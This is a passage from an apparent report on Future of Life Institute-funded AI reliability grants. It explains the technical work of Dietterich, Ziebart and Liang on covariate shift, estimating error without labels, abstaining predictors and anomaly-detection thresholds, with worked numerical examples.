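Liang had already published on a statistical technique for models with hidden variables, and he used it in one of the three parts of his proposal. The other two parts, on changed conditions and on detecting failure, were further from the language research he was best known for.

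According to AIhub, a website about AI research, Dietterich is best known for combining several learned models into one, and much of his research was motivated by ecology. His group had also worked on anomaly detection before 2015. According to the progress report in Revathi Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a page on FLI's website, the team rebuilt its test problems for anomaly detection during the first year, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft paper. Revathi Kumar wrote for FLI and is not the Kumar who led one of the nine projects.

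The table compares the teams' past work with their plans, not with what they later did, so it cannot show whether any of the nine was relabelling old work.

### Dietterich and the "unknown unknowns"

Dietterich gave the fullest public explanation of why his research was about safety. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the awards, he divided AI research into stages. Early researchers dealt with "known knowns", such as chess, where the program has complete information about the position. From the 1980s, researchers worked on "known unknowns", using probability to represent identified uncertainties. He said the FLI grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", aspects of the world that the designers had not anticipated.

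He developed this idea in his presidential address to the AAAI in Phoenix on 14 February 2016, which FLI lists among its grantees' presentations. The printed version, Dietterich (2017), *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, takes its title from an essay by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who had died shortly before the address. Minsky had contrasted computer programs, which almost any error can stop, with people, who usually know several ways to do something and try another when one fails.

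Dietterich began with AI's recent successes. Google's speech recogniser had cut its word error rate from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. In a standard image recognition test, the share of pictures for which none of a system's five best guesses was right had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. This progress was encouraging companies and governments to use AI where mistakes can kill people or cause great financial damage. His examples were self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, the power grid and autonomous weapons. He thought the technology was not yet robust enough for these uses, and he favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

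Dietterich then listed five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: mistakes by human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model omits. The list overlaps considerably with FLI's call. Badly specified goals are a problem of validity, cyberattack is a problem of security, and operators' mistakes bear on control. Dietterich concentrated on the last two items on his list, especially what the model omits.

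An obvious reply is that engineers should build more complete models. Dietterich gave two reasons why this would not work. The first is that nobody can list everything that might matter. A driver can name many conditions for a car to start, such as fuel and a charged battery, but will not think to add that there must be no potato in the exhaust pipe. Nor can anyone list all the consequences of an action. The second reason comes from a rough rule of machine learning:

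*error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size*

If a model becomes ten times as complex, it needs about ten times as much data to keep the same error rate. A model of everything would therefore need an impossible amount of data. Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete and partly incorrect model.

This is a problem because AI systems are usually designed to choose whatever action scores best according to the model, and that action often lies at the edge of what the model allows. Suppose a planner's model puts a bridge's limit at 20 tonnes, and the planner scores higher for heavier loads. A cautious planner would leave a margin, but this one will send a lorry weighing exactly 20 tonnes, and the bridge may fail if the true limit is 19.

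The address also qualifies Dietterich's 2015 statement that the grant would launch work on unknown unknowns. It listed eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing, four of them for unknown unknowns. He still thought that AI was entering a new period in which these problems would become central. That claim is about what the field should attend to, so it can be right even if the individual methods are not new.

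In an interview on Kumar's page, a page updated in or after 2018, Dietterich said that the big risk with AI is the same as with any software: "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing." He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had done what its programmers told it to do rather than gone rogue. On this view, AI safety extends ordinary software engineering. Dietterich's undated slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, define a robust system as one that remains "safe and successful" despite problems including sensor failures and breakdowns in human teams.

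Other grantees also described their work in terms that suited their colleagues. In June 2016 Dietterich and Liang helped organise the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at a leading machine learning conference. Nathan Fulton, who worked with Platzer, presented research from the grant at a workshop on "Safe AI" for systems that combine computing and motion. Ziebart organised a workshop on ethics that invited papers on superintelligence, which he had left out of the public texts of his proposal.

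### Relabelling and relevance

The public texts are good evidence on whether the researchers described their subjects in a new way and whether those subjects matter for safety. Only the teams' later publications can settle the separate question of whether they went on to do different work.

Some AI researchers had described work in this way before. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 paper in which Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, who later received an FLI grant, argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. An AAAI panel of 2008–09 also recommended research on how to verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, partly in response to worries about runaway machine intelligence.

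The nine researchers differed in how they presented their work. Platzer's field had always been about safety, and Rubinstein described his work as security research both before and after he applied. The language of AI safety was newer for Aiken, Ermon, Li, Liang and Ziebart, whose earlier papers were mostly about programs, algorithms or accuracy. Dietterich went furthest, using that language to describe a new stage in the history of his field.

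How recently a subject was first described as safety research does not determine whether it matters for safety. Statisticians worried about unrepresentative data long before anyone built a self-driving car, and the problem became more serious when machines began to act on their predictions. Researchers may also describe work in terms of safety when it has little to do with safety, as with Li's plan to make training more automatic.

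The nine subjects are relevant under different conditions. Any system that learns from past data can meet something new, however capable it is, so the problem that Dietterich, Li, Liang and Ziebart studied is likely to last even if their methods do not. Attackers have more to gain as learning systems control more, which supports Rubinstein's case. Platzer's proofs help where engineers can write down both the physics and the requirement, as they can for aircraft that must not collide, but help much less where nobody can state a system's purpose precisely. Kumar's problem matters only if advanced machines reason by formal proof, and Steunebrink doubted that they could rely on it.

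Almost any research that makes software more dependable would help make some future AI system safer, so a funder with about $7 million needs to know which projects would help most, not just which are relevant. None of the nine tried to say how much of the total risk their project would remove.

FLI funded one project on that question, Owen Cotton-Barratt's proposal to model how the value of safety research depends on when human-level AI arrives and how it works. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, he warned that researchers are "near-sighted" and find close problems easier to solve. But he also saw a reason to start with those problems, because other people can take up long-term questions later, while work on near-term ones has to happen soon or not at all. In his abstract, he wrote that direct work on safety is better if human-level AI is close, and that theory and building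 up the field matter more if it is far off. By that reasoning, the value of Li's project depends partly on whether advanced AI will use deep networks, and the value of all nine projects depends partly on when human-level AI will arrive, which none of their leaders tried to estimate in public.

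## Can a learner be trusted when conditions change?

Ziebart's project was based on the idea that a learning system should become less confident as its inputs move away from its training data. The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift often fails when the shift is large, and Ziebart had begun work on an alternative before he applied to FLI.

### Reweighting the training data

Let p_source(*x*) be the distribution of inputs in training and p_target(*x*) the distribution in use. The standard remedy for a mismatch between them multiplies the error on each training example by p_target(*x*)/p_source(*x*), so inputs that are rare in training but common in use count for more. If every input that can occur in use can also occur in training, this gives the right answer with unlimited data, because the p_source in the weight cancels the p_source that generated the example.

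Reweighting can fail when the training set is finite. Suppose that one in 1,000 photographs from a source shows a street at night, and that engineers train a pedestrian detector on 1,000 of them for a car that will drive at night half the time. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, and each day photograph a weight of about 0.5. A typical training set contains one night photograph, which counts as much as the other 999 together. If it happens to show an empty road, the detector may learn that there are no pedestrians at night. About 37% of such training sets contain no night photographs, so reweighting cannot help.

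Statisticians measure this loss of information by the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each example. Here it is about four, so the 1,000 weighted photographs provide roughly as much information as four unweighted ones.

Liu and Ziebart describe the same two symptoms in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014). The model becomes overconfident because it mostly fits a handful of points, and it varies greatly between training sets because the heavily weighted points do. They add that mathematicians had proved error bounds for reweighting only where the average weight over the inputs in use is finite. If the training inputs and the inputs in use both follow bell curves, that average becomes infinite once the variance in use is at least twice the variance in training. Li, Lam and Prusty confirm in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*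 (2020) that large shifts make reweighting unstable, and warn that one alternative, a flexible regression without weights, is biased when the training set is small.

### Preparing for the worst case

Liu and Ziebart replaced the weights with a game between a predictor and an imaginary opponent. The predictor assigns a probability P(*y* | *x*) to each possible answer. The opponent sets the probability R(*y* | *x*) that each answer is correct, aiming to make the predictor's loss on the target inputs as large as possible. The opponent's only constraint is that its answers on the training inputs must reproduce certain statistics of the real training data. These statistics are averages of functions φ(*x*, *y*), such as the average brightness of photographs that contain a pedestrian.

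Liu and Ziebart used log loss, which is −log P, where P is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that always gives the correct answer 50% has a loss of 1 each time. A predictor that gives the correct answer only 1% has a loss of about 6.6, so confident mistakes lead to large losses.

The solution takes two steps. First, the result of this game is the same whichever player moves first. If the predictor knew R, its best choice would be P = R, and its average loss would be the entropy of R, a measure of uncertainty. The opponent therefore picks the most uncertain answers that still match the training statistics. Second, that is a constrained maximisation, which Lagrange multipliers solve. With one multiplier for each statistic, collected in θ, and a term λ(*x*) that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the condition for the maximum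 is

−p_target(*x*) [log P(*y* | *x*) + 1] + p_source(*x*) θ·φ(*x*, *y*) + λ(*x*) = 0

The first term contains p_target because the loss counts on the target inputs, and the second contains p_source because the statistics come from the training inputs. Dividing by p_target(*x*) gives Liu and Ziebart's formula:

P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp[ (p_source(*x*)/p_target(*x*)) θ·φ(*x*, *y*) ]

The ratio p_source/p_target is the inverse of the weight used in the standard remedy, p_target/p_source. Where training data are scarce, the standard weight becomes very large, while its inverse shrinks towards zero and pulls the prediction towards an even split.

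Suppose the detector's score θ·φ is 4 points higher for "pedestrian" than for "no pedestrian". Where an input is as likely in training as in the target conditions, the ratio is 1 and the detector's confidence in "pedestrian" is e⁴/(1 + e⁴), or 98%. Where the input is a tenth as likely in training, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and the confidence to 60%. Where it is a hundredth as likely, the confidence is 51%. An ordinary classifier would report 98% in all three cases.

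At a ratio of 2, the detector's confidence rises to 99.97%, because the game hardly penalises mistakes on inputs that are rare in use. If the engineers have misjudged which inputs will be rare, the detector will be most certain about the wrong ones. The method needs p_target in advance, and Liu and Ziebart assume that engineers can estimate it from plenty of unlabelled data. That is reasonable for a hospital that already holds its new patients' records, but much less so for a car in its first sandstorm, the kind of event Dietterich meant by "unknown unknowns".

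They tested the robust method on four small public datasets about poisonous mushrooms, car quality, finished tic-tac-toe games and nursery school applications. For each dataset, they drew 50 deliberately biased training sets and 50 unbiased test sets. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 1, and the robust classifier's average loss was below that on all four datasets. On the first three, ordinary training and reweighting both had losses above 1, so a user would have done better to predict 50% every time. On the nursery data, both did better than the robust method because the patterns in the biased samples held elsewhere. The robust method's advantage therefore depends on how misleading the training data are, which an engineer cannot know without labelled target data.

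### What the grant produced

The National Science Foundation funded the 2014 paper. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists two papers under Ziebart's name for the grant.

Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, carried the game over to regression, the prediction of a number instead of a category. They start from a baseline guess, and the opponent again chooses the worst answers that match the training statistics. If the baseline is a bell curve and the statistics involve *y* and *y*², the prediction is also a bell curve, with

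1/variance = 1/(baseline variance) + (p_source(*x*)/p_target(*x*)) × *k*

where *k* is a number learned from the data. With a baseline standard deviation of 10 and *k* = 1, the predicted standard deviation is about 1 where the ratio is 1, about 3 where it is 0.1, and about 7 where it is 0.01. The error bar widens by itself as the training data thin out. Chen and colleagues report benefits on several regression tasks.

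*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) later applied the method of Chen and colleagues to a control engineering problem, landing a drone whose aerodynamics near the ground are only partly known. The aerodynamics do not change, but a new trajectory takes the drone through states that are rare in its flight data, which is covariate shift. The 2019 paper uses the method to predict the unknown forces with a margin of uncertainty, and uses that margin to certify safety. The grant paper thus served the kind of purpose that Ziebart had described to FLI.

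The second paper, *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Liu and colleagues, 2016), acknowledges the FLI grant by number and addresses a different problem. Engineers usually want the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes, but finding it is generally intractable, so they minimise a substitute loss that is easier to work with. For problems with more than two categories, the popular substitutes either were not guaranteed to lead to the best classifier, even with unlimited data, or performed poorly in practice.

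Fathony and colleagues let an opponent choose the training labels, subject to matching the real data's statistics, and counted mistakes directly. They proved that this game is equivalent to ordinary training with a new loss. Let ψ_*j* be the score of category *j* minus the score of the correct category. The loss is the largest value, over all non-empty sets *S* of categories, of

(Σ_{*j* in *S*} ψ_*j* + |*S*| − 1) / |*S*|

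If the correct category scores 2 and its two rivals score 1.5 and 0, the largest value is (0 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25, which comes from the set containing the correct category and its closer rival. If the correct category leads every rival by at least 1 point, the loss is zero.

The paper proves that this loss leads to the best classifier, given enough data and a flexible enough model. It also compares the method with three versions of the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin between categories. The tests used 12 public datasets with 3 to 15 categories and 20 random splits of each. With simple linear models, the new method averaged 81.6% accuracy, against 81.3%, 81.0% and 68.8% for the others. With more flexible models, all four were within half a point of each other, and the new method was slightly ahead at 85.1%.

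Fathony and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test data came from the same source, and the experiment gives no evidence about how the classifier performs when conditions change. The theory is a contribution to machine learning, but on its own it makes a better general classifier, which is close to the capability research that FLI wanted to leave to others. In its report, FLI justified the paper by its guarantees, which might make more kinds of verification possible.

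In his abstract for the Future of Life Institute, Ziebart promised a cost-sensitive method for covariate shift, meaning one that weights some mistakes more heavily than others. He also promised experiments on active learning, in which the system chooses which examples people label and so creates a shift itself. Neither listed paper presents this work. Chen and colleagues handled shift without such weighting, and Fathony and colleagues treated all mistakes as equal and left out shift. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), from the same line of research, comes closer because it extends the 2014 game to many loss functions.

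In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, Ziebart explains that ten people asked to draw a box around a partly hidden person will probably draw ten different boxes. He, Sima Behpour and Kris Kitani trained object detectors to allow for such disagreement, and the article reports that their approach improved by over 16% on the best rival that used artificially varied training data. The test involved ambiguous answers, so it provides little evidence about Ziebart's other example, a detector that recognises 80% of objects by day and perhaps 40% on a rainy night.

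### Liang's "safe" family

Ziebart's opponent changes the answers while the target inputs stay fixed. Liang proposed to leave the conditions themselves open. The first part of his plan, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, was to use minimax optimisation to train models suitable for any target distribution within a "safe" family. In symbols, training looks for the model *f* that achieves

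min over *f* of max over *q* in *Q* of E_*q*[loss(*f*)]

where *Q* is the family of conditions the system might meet.

Suppose that 95% of the training photographs show daytime. Detector A is right on 99% of day photographs and 60% of night ones, while detector B is right on 94% and 90%. A's average accuracy is 97% and B's is 94%, so ordinary training selects A. If *Q* contains every mixture of day and night, A's worst-case accuracy is 60% and B's is 90%, so minimax training selects B. A is still the better choice as long as night photographs make up less than a seventh of the total, so the decision depends on how far the user trusts that the mixture will stay near the one in training.

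The method then depends on the choice of *Q*. A family that is too narrow leaves out the conditions that cause harm, while one that is too wide makes the model less accurate by preparing it for conditions that will never occur. Liang's public abstract does not define "safe", and defining it may be the hardest part of the plan, because the designer has to say in advance which changes are possible.

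The two papers that FLI listed under Liang in 2016 are about knowing when a model is likely to be wrong, and neither uses minimax training. His laboratory took that up later. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites papers by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) and Sagawa and colleagues (2020), both co-authored by Liang, as examples of training a model to be robust across a family of distributions that includes the one it meets in use. Because the 2018 and 2020 papers came out after FLI's 2016 list, the list cannot connect them to the grant, and they are better described as later work with the same aim than as results of FLI's funding.

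### Objections and replies

Ziebart's method needs a density ratio, which is very hard to estimate for complicated inputs because errors multiply. If an input consists of 100 independent measurements and the estimate is 5% too high on each, the combined ratio is about 130 times the true value. In the pedestrian example, a true ratio of 0.1 would become 13, and the detector's cautious 60% would become near certainty. Liu and Ziebart treated estimation of the ratio as a separate problem, although they capped the ratios in their experiments to limit such errors.

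Engineers can estimate the ratio p_source/p_target by training a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of coming from the training set, the ratio for that photograph is about 9. This is easier than modelling the distribution of all photographs, but it is least reliable where the two sets barely overlap, which is also where caution matters most.

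Another reply, *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), reduces the dependence on the ratio by pairing reweighting with a model *m*(*x*) that predicts the answer directly. Such "doubly robust" estimators generally average *m*(*x*) over the target inputs and add the reweighted average of *y* − *m*(*x*) over the training examples. If *m* is right, this correction averages to zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are right, it removes the errors in *m*. If both are badly wrong, neither guarantee holds. This technique is also a fix for reweighting, so it does not directly help Ziebart's formula.

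Critics can also object that worst-case methods are too cautious, since a detector that reports 50% on every night photograph is useless. Ziebart's own group acknowledged in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) that the method can be very certain on much of the training data and far too uncertain on the target data if it matches too few statistics. They addressed this with kernels, which compare examples in pairs and so match a huge number of statistics without listing them. Each extra statistic leaves the opponent less freedom. They proved that the improved method converges on the right answer with enough data, and it beat its competitors both on artificially biased datasets and on some with natural shifts. In 2014, Liu and Ziebart had proposed letting experts tell the system which patterns they expect to hold in the new conditions.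 If the expert asserts that all the reweighted statistics carry over, the method becomes ordinary reweighting.

A model needs no correction for covariate shift if it can represent the relation between input and answer exactly and has enough data to learn it. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, notes for a course at Columbia University, calls this adapting to the shift "for free". One condition is that the error in the model's learned parameters must bound its error on the target data. Whether engineers need Ziebart's caution therefore depends partly on how well their model fits the world, which nobody can check in regions without data.

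### Current practice

Ziebart's formula was meant to replace reweighting, but the 2024 paper on misspecified regression still calls reweighting perhaps the most common correction for covariate shift. Researchers continued to develop the adversarial approach. *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which Ziebart co-authored, added fairness requirements to the worst-case game.

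For the largest models of 2026, neither approach applies directly. Nobody can write down p_source(*x*) for text drawn from much of the public web, or p_target(*x*) for whatever users will type next year. Developers instead train on broader data, which makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, train further on examples from the intended use, and test under altered conditions, such as images with artificial blur or noise. These measures reduce the shift but give no guarantee for inputs that still fall outside the training data, and on those inputs a large model can be as overconfident as a small one.

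## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Liang and Dietterich both wanted systems that warn when their answers become unreliable, so that a person or a backup can take over. A low confidence score is a poor warning sign, because a network can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Liang's group looked instead at agreement between predictors, and Dietterich's group measured how unusual each input was.

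### Liang's project

Liang held the largest of the nine reliability grants. Besides training models for a family of conditions, he planned to learn the hidden causes behind the data from averages that an engineer can compute without knowing those causes. He also planned to run tests while a system is in use and switch to a fallback when its assumptions fail. In an interview in Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016), he argued that average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, asking "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" The same page lists two papers from the grant.

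A hospital that adopts a diagnostic program has plenty of records for its own patients but may not yet have confirmed diagnoses, so nobody can count the program's mistakes. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) proved that engineers can still estimate the error rate if each input splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The views might be a blood test, a scan and the patient's description of the symptoms. Independence means that, among patients who have the disease, a worrying scan does not make a worrying blood test any more or less likely.

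A simplified case with three classifiers shows why this works. Each classifier uses one view to answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. Call their unknown accuracies *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which rearranges to

(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) = 2*a*₁₂ − 1

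The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Suppose that the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so 2*p*₁ − 1 = 0.8 and the first classifier is 90% accurate. The other two are 80% and 70% accurate, and the engineers have found all three figures without using any diagnoses.

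The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. The engineers cannot tell from agreement alone whether their three classifiers are good or usually wrong, so they have to assume that the classifiers are better than chance. Steinhardt and Liang face the same ambiguity in the general case. If the meanings of the digits 0 and 1 were swapped after training, the unlabelled images would look the same. Their method therefore reports the lowest error rate consistent with the data.

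The full method covers any number of categories and graded penalties such as log loss. It averages the products of the views' scores, taken in pairs and in threes, and uses these averages to solve for the typical score that each view gives to each category. It needs more examples when there are more categories, and more still if one of them is rare, but the number does not depend on the size of the model. The method also allows the new data to differ greatly from the training data, even in the relation between input and answer, which covariate shift assumes is unchanged.

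Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each image from three different images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then darkened the edges to simulate a change in conditions. They trained a classifier on 10,000 ordinary images and used 10,000 unlabelled ones to estimate its error accurately at various levels of darkening. Retraining the classifier to minimise the estimated error made it worse under slight darkening but much better under heavy darkening. The experiment shows that the mathematics works in practice, but because they built the images to satisfy the independence assumption, it gives no evidence about how often real data meet that assumption.

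The method fails when the classifiers make mistakes together. Suppose fog makes all three wrong on 10% of images. On the rest, they err independently and keep their accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their true accuracies across all images fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But a shared mistake counts as agreement, so the pairs now agree on 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8% of images, and the equations give accuracies of 90%, 83% and 74%. The engineers would overestimate every classifier by about ten percentage points in the conditions they were worried about. Three copies of one bad classifier would always agree, so the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%.

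Steinhardt and Liang acknowledged that the three-view assumption was the most restrictive part of their work. They proved that the views only need to be independent within finer groups, such as each of two ways of writing a 4, as long as the groups can be told apart using the views. They left open what happens when the views are partly dependent. The estimate also applies to a whole batch of inputs, so a hospital could learn from it that the program is wrong 15% of the time but not which patients it has misdiagnosed.

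### Answering only when every model agrees

The second paper, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), deals with individual answers. It presents a system designed to either give a correct answer or say "don't know". The system answers only when every model consistent with the training data gives the same answer. If the true rule is one of those models, a unanimous answer must be correct, because the true rule gives it too.

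Their application was translating questions into the formal language of a database. Each word contributes zero or more symbols to the translation, and the system has to learn which. Suppose that it has seen translations of three phrases:

- "cities in Iowa" becomes *city, IA*
- "cities in Ohio" becomes *city, OH*
- "area of Iowa" becomes *area, IA*.

These examples do not show whether "cities" or "in" contributes the symbol *city*, or whether "area" or "of" contributes *area*, so four sets of word meanings fit the data. All four translate "area of Ohio" as *area, OH*, so the system answers. Two translate "in Ohio" as *OH* and the other two translate it as *city, OH*, so the system abstains.

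Real vocabularies allow far too many sets of meanings to list. Khani and colleagues therefore wrote the problem as a matrix equation, *SM* = *T*, where each row of *S* counts the words in a training question, the same row of *T* counts the symbols in its translation, and *M* holds the unknown meanings. They proved that the system need only compare two suitably random solutions, because with probability 1 these differ on any question where any two solutions differ. In the simplest version, the system answers if it can build the new question by adding and subtracting old ones. "Area of Ohio", for example, is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". An unrepresentative training set, even one chosen by an adversary, makes the system abstain more often but does not make it wrong. A version that needs more computation keeps this guarantee even if someone has altered a limited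 number of the translations.

Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete translation for 59%, with no mistakes. For complete translations, that is about 165 correct answers and 115 abstentions. Zero errors in 165 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee does not apply here, because they say their assumptions are false for real questions. They also simplified the data, for instance by replacing place names with their types, and removed training examples that did not fit the model.

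An earlier system of Liang's had reached 91.1% precision and recall on the same dataset, or about 255 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier methods relied more on hand-designed features. If the figures are compared directly, abstention loses 90 correct answers and avoids 25 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is likely for their opening example, a question about how many painkillers to take, but unlikely for a geography quiz. Khani and colleagues suggest using the method to certify some of another system's answers, or to filter questions first and leave the remaining ones to people.

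Liang's group also worked on tracing a mistake to its source. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Koh and Liang, is not on FLI's list for the grant, but Liang described its method in his interview. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. The change in the model's parameters per unit of extra weight on example *i* is −*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the slope of the error on that example and *H* describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set.

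Suppose a model predicts the average of ten past readings. Nine of them are 20, and one, from a faulty sensor, is 70, so the prediction is 25. The formula estimates that removing the faulty reading would lower the prediction by (70 − 25)/10 = 4.5, to 20.5, while the true answer is 20. Using the formula instead of retraining saves almost no time here, but it saves a lot for a model that takes days to retrain. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the formula to individual predictions and gives each training example a score, which is positive if removing the example would make the model less confident. The scores help an engineer investigate a suspicious answer, but only after someone has suspected it.

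### Dietterich's project and anomaly scores

Dietterich's project dealt with the "unknown unknowns" of his presidential address. His technical abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, proposes to make classifiers behave safely when they meet new categories of object, and to make agents that learn by trial and error avoid risks their designers had not modelled.

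The team began with an existing technique called conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Engineers first measure how badly the correct label fits on labelled examples kept out of training, and find the level of misfit that only 5% of them exceed. For each new input, the program lists every label whose misfit is below that level. If new inputs come from the same source as those examples, the list contains the correct label about 95% of the time. An empty list counts as abstention.

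According to Revathi Kumar's page on the project, conformal prediction worked very well in the first year when the test objects belonged to known categories, but gave terrible results for objects from new ones. As the training set grew, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) became more confident that the new objects belonged to the old categories. The team saw a similar effect in a deep network trained on small photographs and tested on pictures from the computer game NetHack. A likely explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between the categories it knows. An unfamiliar object may lie far from every boundary, well inside the region assigned to a known category, and more data makes the boundaries more precise without marking the outer limits of the known categories.

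Anomaly detection addresses this by measuring how typical an input is before the system interprets it. *Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem in terms of data that mix "nominal" points with "anomaly" points generated by a different process. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The team relied mainly on the Isolation Forest, an algorithm published in 2008. It cuts the data at random places until every point is alone, repeats this many times, and counts how many cuts each point needed. Unusual points need few. Suppose everyone in a dataset is aged between 20 and 30 except one person, who is 90. The first cut falls at random between 20 and 90, so it has a 60 in 70 chance, or 86%, of landing above 30 and isolating the oldest person. This algorithm performed best in the team's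 rebuilt tests. The team also found that several detectors needed only about 500 to 2,000 examples to learn, then got slightly worse as the data grew. The team could explain the fast learning but was still studying the decline.

*Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2016), the only paper on FLI's list for Dietterich's grant, explains the fast learning. It treats an anomaly as an input that matches a rare pattern, such as a combination of measurements that occurs in fewer than one case in a hundred, and relates the amount of data a detector needs to the complexity of its set of patterns. Under the textbook bound on sample size, a detector needs about 2,100 examples to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 patterns, all to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a million patterns it needs about 3,500. The requirement can be small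 because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns, but it rises steeply if the detector must measure much rarer ones.

This result is about statistical rarity, and a rare input may be harmless. In their slides, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish statistical anomalies from semantic ones, such as a threat to security, and note that every object is unusual in some way. A detector can learn what is rare from a few thousand examples and still be useless if rarity has little to do with danger.

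### Setting the alarm threshold

A score is useful only with a threshold, which is difficult to choose without examples of the unforeseen objects. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose one with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the result holds within a chosen margin and with a chosen probability. The paper acknowledges FLI funding, so it counts as an output of the programme. Its first author, Si Liu, is not the Anqi Liu who worked with Ziebart.

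Their example is a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists have a clean collection of known species and a new sample that includes some unknown ones, which the paper calls aliens. Nobody has labelled the new sample, but the scientists can estimate what fraction α of it is alien. Let F₀(*t*) be the share of known insects that score below a threshold *t*, Fₐ(*t*) the share of aliens, and Fₘ(*t*) the share of the whole new sample. The sample is a mixture, so

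Fₘ(*t*) = (1 − α)F₀(*t*) + αFₐ(*t*)

and therefore

Fₐ(*t*) = [Fₘ(*t*) − (1 − α)F₀(*t*)] / α

Suppose that α is 20%, that 90% of known insects score below *t*, and that 73% of the new sample do. Then Fₐ(*t*) = (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.9)/0.2 = 0.05, so 95% of the aliens score above *t* and set off the alarm. In a sample of 1,000 insects, the scientists would have to examine 270, of which 190 would be aliens and 80 false alarms. They can calculate this without having seen an alien. A poor anomaly detector would give more false alarms, but the guarantee on detection would still hold.

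The division by α makes the method sensitive to small errors. If the true figure for the new sample were 74%, the detection rate would be 90%, because an error of one percentage point becomes five. With α at 1%, it would become a hundred. Liu and colleagues proved that the threshold catches at least a share 1 − *q* − ε of aliens, with probability 1 − δ, if each of the two collections contains more than

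*n* = ½ ln[2/(1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples, where *q* is the share of aliens the user is willing to miss and ε is the extra margin for sampling error. With both set at 5%, 95% confidence and α at 20%, each collection needs about 71,000 examples to guarantee that the scientists catch 90% of the aliens. If only 1% of the sample is alien, each needs about 35 million.

In simulations with 10% aliens and a target of 98%, the method caught 97.5% of them with 10,000 examples per collection, far fewer than the roughly 860,000 the theorem required to guarantee that rate. With 1% aliens and only 100 examples, it caught 71%. On six public datasets, it raised false alarms on between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar items, and the rate was higher still on images.

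The scientists also need a good estimate of α. An overestimate keeps the guarantee but causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by up to one percentage point, false alarms rose by between 1 and 34 points. They had no method for finding a guaranteed upper bound on α. In a longer journal version, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating α from data.

In Creighton's 2018 interview, *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, Dietterich said his team could guarantee, with high probability, that it would find 99% of new objects. The guarantee assumes that future new objects come from the same source as those in the sample, which is fair for insects in one river system but much less so for objects on a road. Liu and colleagues state that the assumption is inappropriate against an adversary, who could choose new objects that look ordinary to the detector.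 The guarantee therefore covers only kinds of unknown object that have already begun to turn up, not the first of a new kind.

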